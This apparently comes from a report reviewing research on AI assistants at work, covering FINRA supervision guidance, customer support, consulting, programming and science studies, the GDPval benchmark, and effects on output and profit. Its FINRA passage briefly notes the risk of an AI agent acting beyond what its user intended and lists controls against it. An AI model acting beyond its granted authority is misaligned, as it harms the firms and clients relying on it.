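A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for everything in it, whichever tool produced the text. A 2026 change to one American state's court rules makes this duty explicit by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

Financial firms are in a similar position. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, included a separate section on generative AI in its annual oversight report, published on 9 December 2025. FINRA reminds firms that their existing obligations still apply when they use these models, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains. A brokerage is therefore still responsible if it sends a client a misleading message that a model wrote.

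McGuireWoods (2025) advises firms to meet those obligations by testing models for accuracy and reliability before use, then monitoring them continuously, with logs of their output and a record of which model produced it. Firms should also keep AI-written communications in their books and records and examine their vendors. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) adds that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures where necessary. If a firm keeps both the logged draft and the version it sent, it can also see which errors its reviewers missed.

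FINRA's 2026 report was the first to discuss agents. Deschamps Marquis, in *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*, mentions the risk that an agent will act beyond what its user intended. According to the consultancy iason, FINRA advises firms to consider whether agents need extra controls, such as restricted access, tracking of every action and defined limits on what they may do.

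## What assistants add in routine work

The calculation of when review is worthwhile used assumed working times, but researchers have measured how assistants affect work in real workplaces. Depending on the study, they measured how long a task takes, the quality of the result, or the amount of finished work that reaches a customer. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in another. A support agent can type replies faster without solving more problems, and a programmer can write twice as much code without releasing twice as many products.

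### Customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an assistant that gave support agents suggested replies during live chats with customers. The agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in business, puts the number of agents at 5,179.

The company gave agents the assistant at different times (a staggered rollout), so the researchers could compare how results changed over the same period for agents who had it and agents still waiting. Suppose agents with the assistant go from 2.0 resolved issues an hour to 2.4, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.1 because it is an easy month. The estimated effect of the assistant is 0.3 issues an hour, which is the first group's gain of 0.4 minus the second group's gain of 0.1.

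Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The gain was 34% for new and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most skilled. Customers were also more positive in the chats, and fewer agents quit. The likely reason for the gains, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), is that the assistant passed on the best agents' practices to the others. The best agents would then have had little to gain, because they already did many of the things it suggested.

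*Generative AI in Action* also reports a newer field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The assistant improved the conversations but not the share of problems that agents resolved, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. The results may differ from those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues because the problems were different. They studied technical support for business customers, where chats are long and an agent who doesn't know the fix can't help. A shopper with a late refund mostly needs the company to pay it, and a better-worded reply doesn't speed that up.

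In both settings, a person read the suggestion before the customer did, and could do so in seconds. An unsuitable suggestion usually wasted only that time. The experience of Alibaba's best agents shows that even those seconds can outweigh the benefit when the person would have written a good reply anyway.

### Email and documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, reports a six-month randomised trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Some of the workers got an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the trial, those who used the tool spent two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours.

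The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work people did, so the trial is good evidence of time saved but not of additional output. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, which is useful to the worker but much less than the time saved on a single well-chosen task. One reason may be that workers can change how they handle email on their own but can't shorten a meeting with colleagues.

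### Inside and outside the frontier

A 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave researchers the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven abilities of language models. The frontier is the boundary of what a model can do, and it is jagged because a model can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

Researchers randomly gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One set of 18 tasks, which included proposing ideas for a new shoe and planning its launch, was within GPT-4's capabilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Those who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

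The researchers designed another task to lie outside the frontier. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed conclusive, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower on average among those using GPT-4.

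GPT-4 therefore made the consultants do worse on the case outside its range. They were skilled enough to solve it on their own, but many accepted a persuasive wrong answer, which is the automation bias described earlier. Today's models would probably solve this case, so the 2023 boundary is out of date, but users still cannot tell from a new task which side of the boundary it is on.

### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

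GDPval, a test by OpenAI, covers a much wider range of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. The test has 30 fully reviewed tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published five per occupation, or 220.

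Each grader works in the task's field. According to Gizmodo, the grader compares the model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which, then rates one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time on GDPval's 220 published tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 84.9% for that model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so the published scores don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

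Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as a professional would score above 50% if there were any ties. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie, for example, it would win or tie 60% of the time. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless ties made up more than about 70% of the total.

The 15.1% also isn't an error rate, because a report can lose to the professional's version over an ugly chart as well as a wrong total. A model's report can also win despite a wrong figure if the professional's report is worse in other ways. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files, 45% on Excel files and only 14% on plain text. Gizmodo reports that the model was especially good at formatting and slide layout, so some of its wins probably came from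 presentation, which plain text doesn't allow.

GDPval tasks are also self-contained, whereas much office work requires finding out what the employer wants. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried current models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This doesn't contradict the GDPval results, because a draft can be better than another person's and still fall short of what an employer would accept. Epoch is one small employer whose work is research, so its result is weak evidence of how models would do at, for example, a month of routine correspondence.

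GDPval is better evidence for using models to write first drafts than for letting them work unsupervised. Going by the score, an office that used GPT-5.5's work without reading it would get something worse than a professional's work about one time in seven. A reader who knows the subject could catch some of those cases and still benefit from the rest.

### Programming: from slower to twice as much

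Studies of programming assistants have found effects ranging from a slowdown to a doubling of output, even though programming should be one of the easiest places for an assistant to help, because programmers can run tests on code in seconds. The results differ partly because some studies used better models and partly because the studies counted different things.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised trials in which companies gave some of their developers an assistant that suggested how to complete lines of code. Among the 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a range of uncertainty from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, as in customer support.

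In an early 2025 trial, METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarizes the trial, which followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

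The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a good reason to be careful with any study that asks people how much time AI saves them.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals range from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no change.

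The true effect was probably larger, because developers who valued AI most avoided the experiment. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

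### A company that asked for twice as much

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

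| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI didn't necessarily cause all the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% came at once when a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect over all the months after a developer started at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these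 methods probably understate a gain that grows with time.

The evidence suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew larger and the number of new features also rose. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company's monthly bill for one of its two main AI tools rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

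Quality is harder to judge. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. But reversals are a crude measure, because a mistake can go unnoticed for months or make the code harder to change without anyone reversing it. The researchers conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment.

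In projects started since 2022, developers submitted about 44% more pull requests after adopting AI, but in older projects the increase was 12% and could have been zero. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. This may also have slowed the developers in METR's study, who worked on mature projects and had knowledge of them that the model largely lacked.

### Rewriting Bun

A developer can review much faster when a program can check the result. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port of about 535,000 lines of Zig code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

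That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could read carefully. But the new version was supposed to behave exactly like the old one, so existing tests could check it. When an attempt failed a test, it harmed nobody and the agent could try again.

Porting software is unusual work because the right answer exists before the work starts. The closest task in an accounts office would be moving a ledger to new software, where every balance must match the old one. When the office closes next month's books, it has no existing answer to check against. The Bun port is also a single success with no comparison group, and tests catch errors only in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

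### Why more code doesn't mean more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether additional code becomes finished products. They linked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub to records of their AI use, and compared AI users with similar developers who had not adopted the tools. Commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% after developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% after they added agents that work alone.

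The gains shrank at each step from writing code to releasing software. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in coding activity led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would therefore greatly overstate the gain.

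The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics shows what that implies. If AI's contribution A and human effort H count equally and both start at 1, then output at this elasticity is

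output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises to only about 1.24. Even if AI's contribution were unlimited, output couldn't exceed 1.26 unless people also did more or handed over more of their part. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the increase in releases that the researchers observed.

Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately, but total app use had not. Some of the extra software may still be valuable to a few users, and a company's internal tools wouldn't appear in a marketplace. The data end in spring 2026, before the latest models, which can do more of the work left to people.

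### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists have adopted assistants faster than people in most other professions. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists with data from 15 million Google Gemini conversations. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. They reported that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

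Checking AI output takes up part of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has five and a quarter left.

About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. A model can suggest ten hypotheses in a minute, but a biologist may need months in the laboratory to test one. A longer list gives scientists more ideas to choose from, but Codreanu and colleagues also found signs of a shift towards safer questions.

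All of these figures are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. The scientists also came from online panels, where, Hall notes, frequent AI users may be more common than in science as a whole. Google, which ran the study with MIT researchers, sells one of the assistants. The reported seven hours could be far from the true figure. The answers about the backlog aren't obviously biased in the same way, since people who like AI have little reason to exaggerate a problem it has caused.

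Scientists' chat records show where they find assistants useful. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The records don't include checks made outside the chat, such as opening a cited paper.

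Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern in 207,049 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used the model most for work it already did well, and less for the problems they considered hardest. Experienced users thus seem to learn roughly which tasks the model can handle. The hours they report saving therefore come from tasks they chose to hand over, and a manager who required AI for every task would probably see a smaller benefit.

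### Usage and profit

Companies are using assistants more and giving them harder work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold.

OpenAI's economists tested whether departments used a new model more if it had improved more at their kind of work on the GDPval benchmark. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34, so the improvement in scores accounts for about 12% of the differences in usage growth. With so few departments, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 15% of the time. GDPval is therefore at most a weak guide to where a company will find a model useful, and usage alone doesn't show that the model helped.

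Profits have changed much less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share had not grown. The figure comes from managers' answers rather than company accounts, and it is difficult to attribute profit to one tool. But models improved greatly and use rose during the year, so the flat share makes large gains at most firms seem unlikely.

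Saving time doesn't by itself raise profit. Suppose 100 employees each save two hours a week on email, a total of 200 hours, or five full-time jobs. If the company keeps the same staff and sells the same amount, its costs rise by the price of the software. The employees may do better work or go home on time. These are real benefits, but neither necessarily raises that year's profit. For profit to rise, the company has to sell more, pay for fewer hours or avoid some other expense.

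### Are gains larger where checking is cheap?

The earlier comparison of theorems and invoices suggests that assistants should help most where people can check the output easily, an error does little harm and a person still makes the decision. Several field results fit this pattern. Support agents and email users can judge a suggestion at a glance and discard it. The Bun port went quickly with tests to check it, but GPT-4 did harm on a business case in which spotting the error required reading all the interviews. Within science, Codreanu similarly compares a mathematical proof, which can be checked by formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system.

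The developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI, even though they could test their code, discard bad suggestions and make every decision themselves. Like Alibaba's best support agents, they were already skilled. A person who already does the work quickly and well gains little from a suggestion and still has to read it. A better rule for when to use an assistant would therefore compare the time needed to check an answer with the time this particular person needs to produce one.

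The gains among beginners also fit the rule poorly, but for a different reason. New support agents gained the most, even though they are worse than experienced agents at spotting bad suggestions and so should find checking harder. This is probably because the suggestions were usually much better than what the new agents would have written themselves. When a model is clearly better than its user at a task, the user can benefit without being a good judge of the answers, as long as occasional errors do little harm. The same lack of judgment would be more dangerous for a beginner preparing tax returns.

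The evidence is weakest on whether a person should make the final decision. In nearly all of these studies a person did, so they don't compare this with an assistant acting alone. The software company came closest to testing it when it let almost a third of its code changes through without human review, and its rate of reversals didn't rise. Human review may have added little, or automated tests and reviews may have replaced it well. It may also matter that a faulty code change is usually much easier to reverse than a payment to the wrong supplier.

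None of the researchers deliberately varied how hard the work was to check. Support, email, programming and science differ in many other ways, including how good the models are at each, and any of these could explain the pattern. An office could test the rule itself by giving clerks the same drafts of supplier letters, attaching the source documents to a random half of the drafts, and planting a few errors in both halves. If easy checking matters as much as the rule implies, clerks should finish the drafts with documents sooner and send out fewer of the errors in them.
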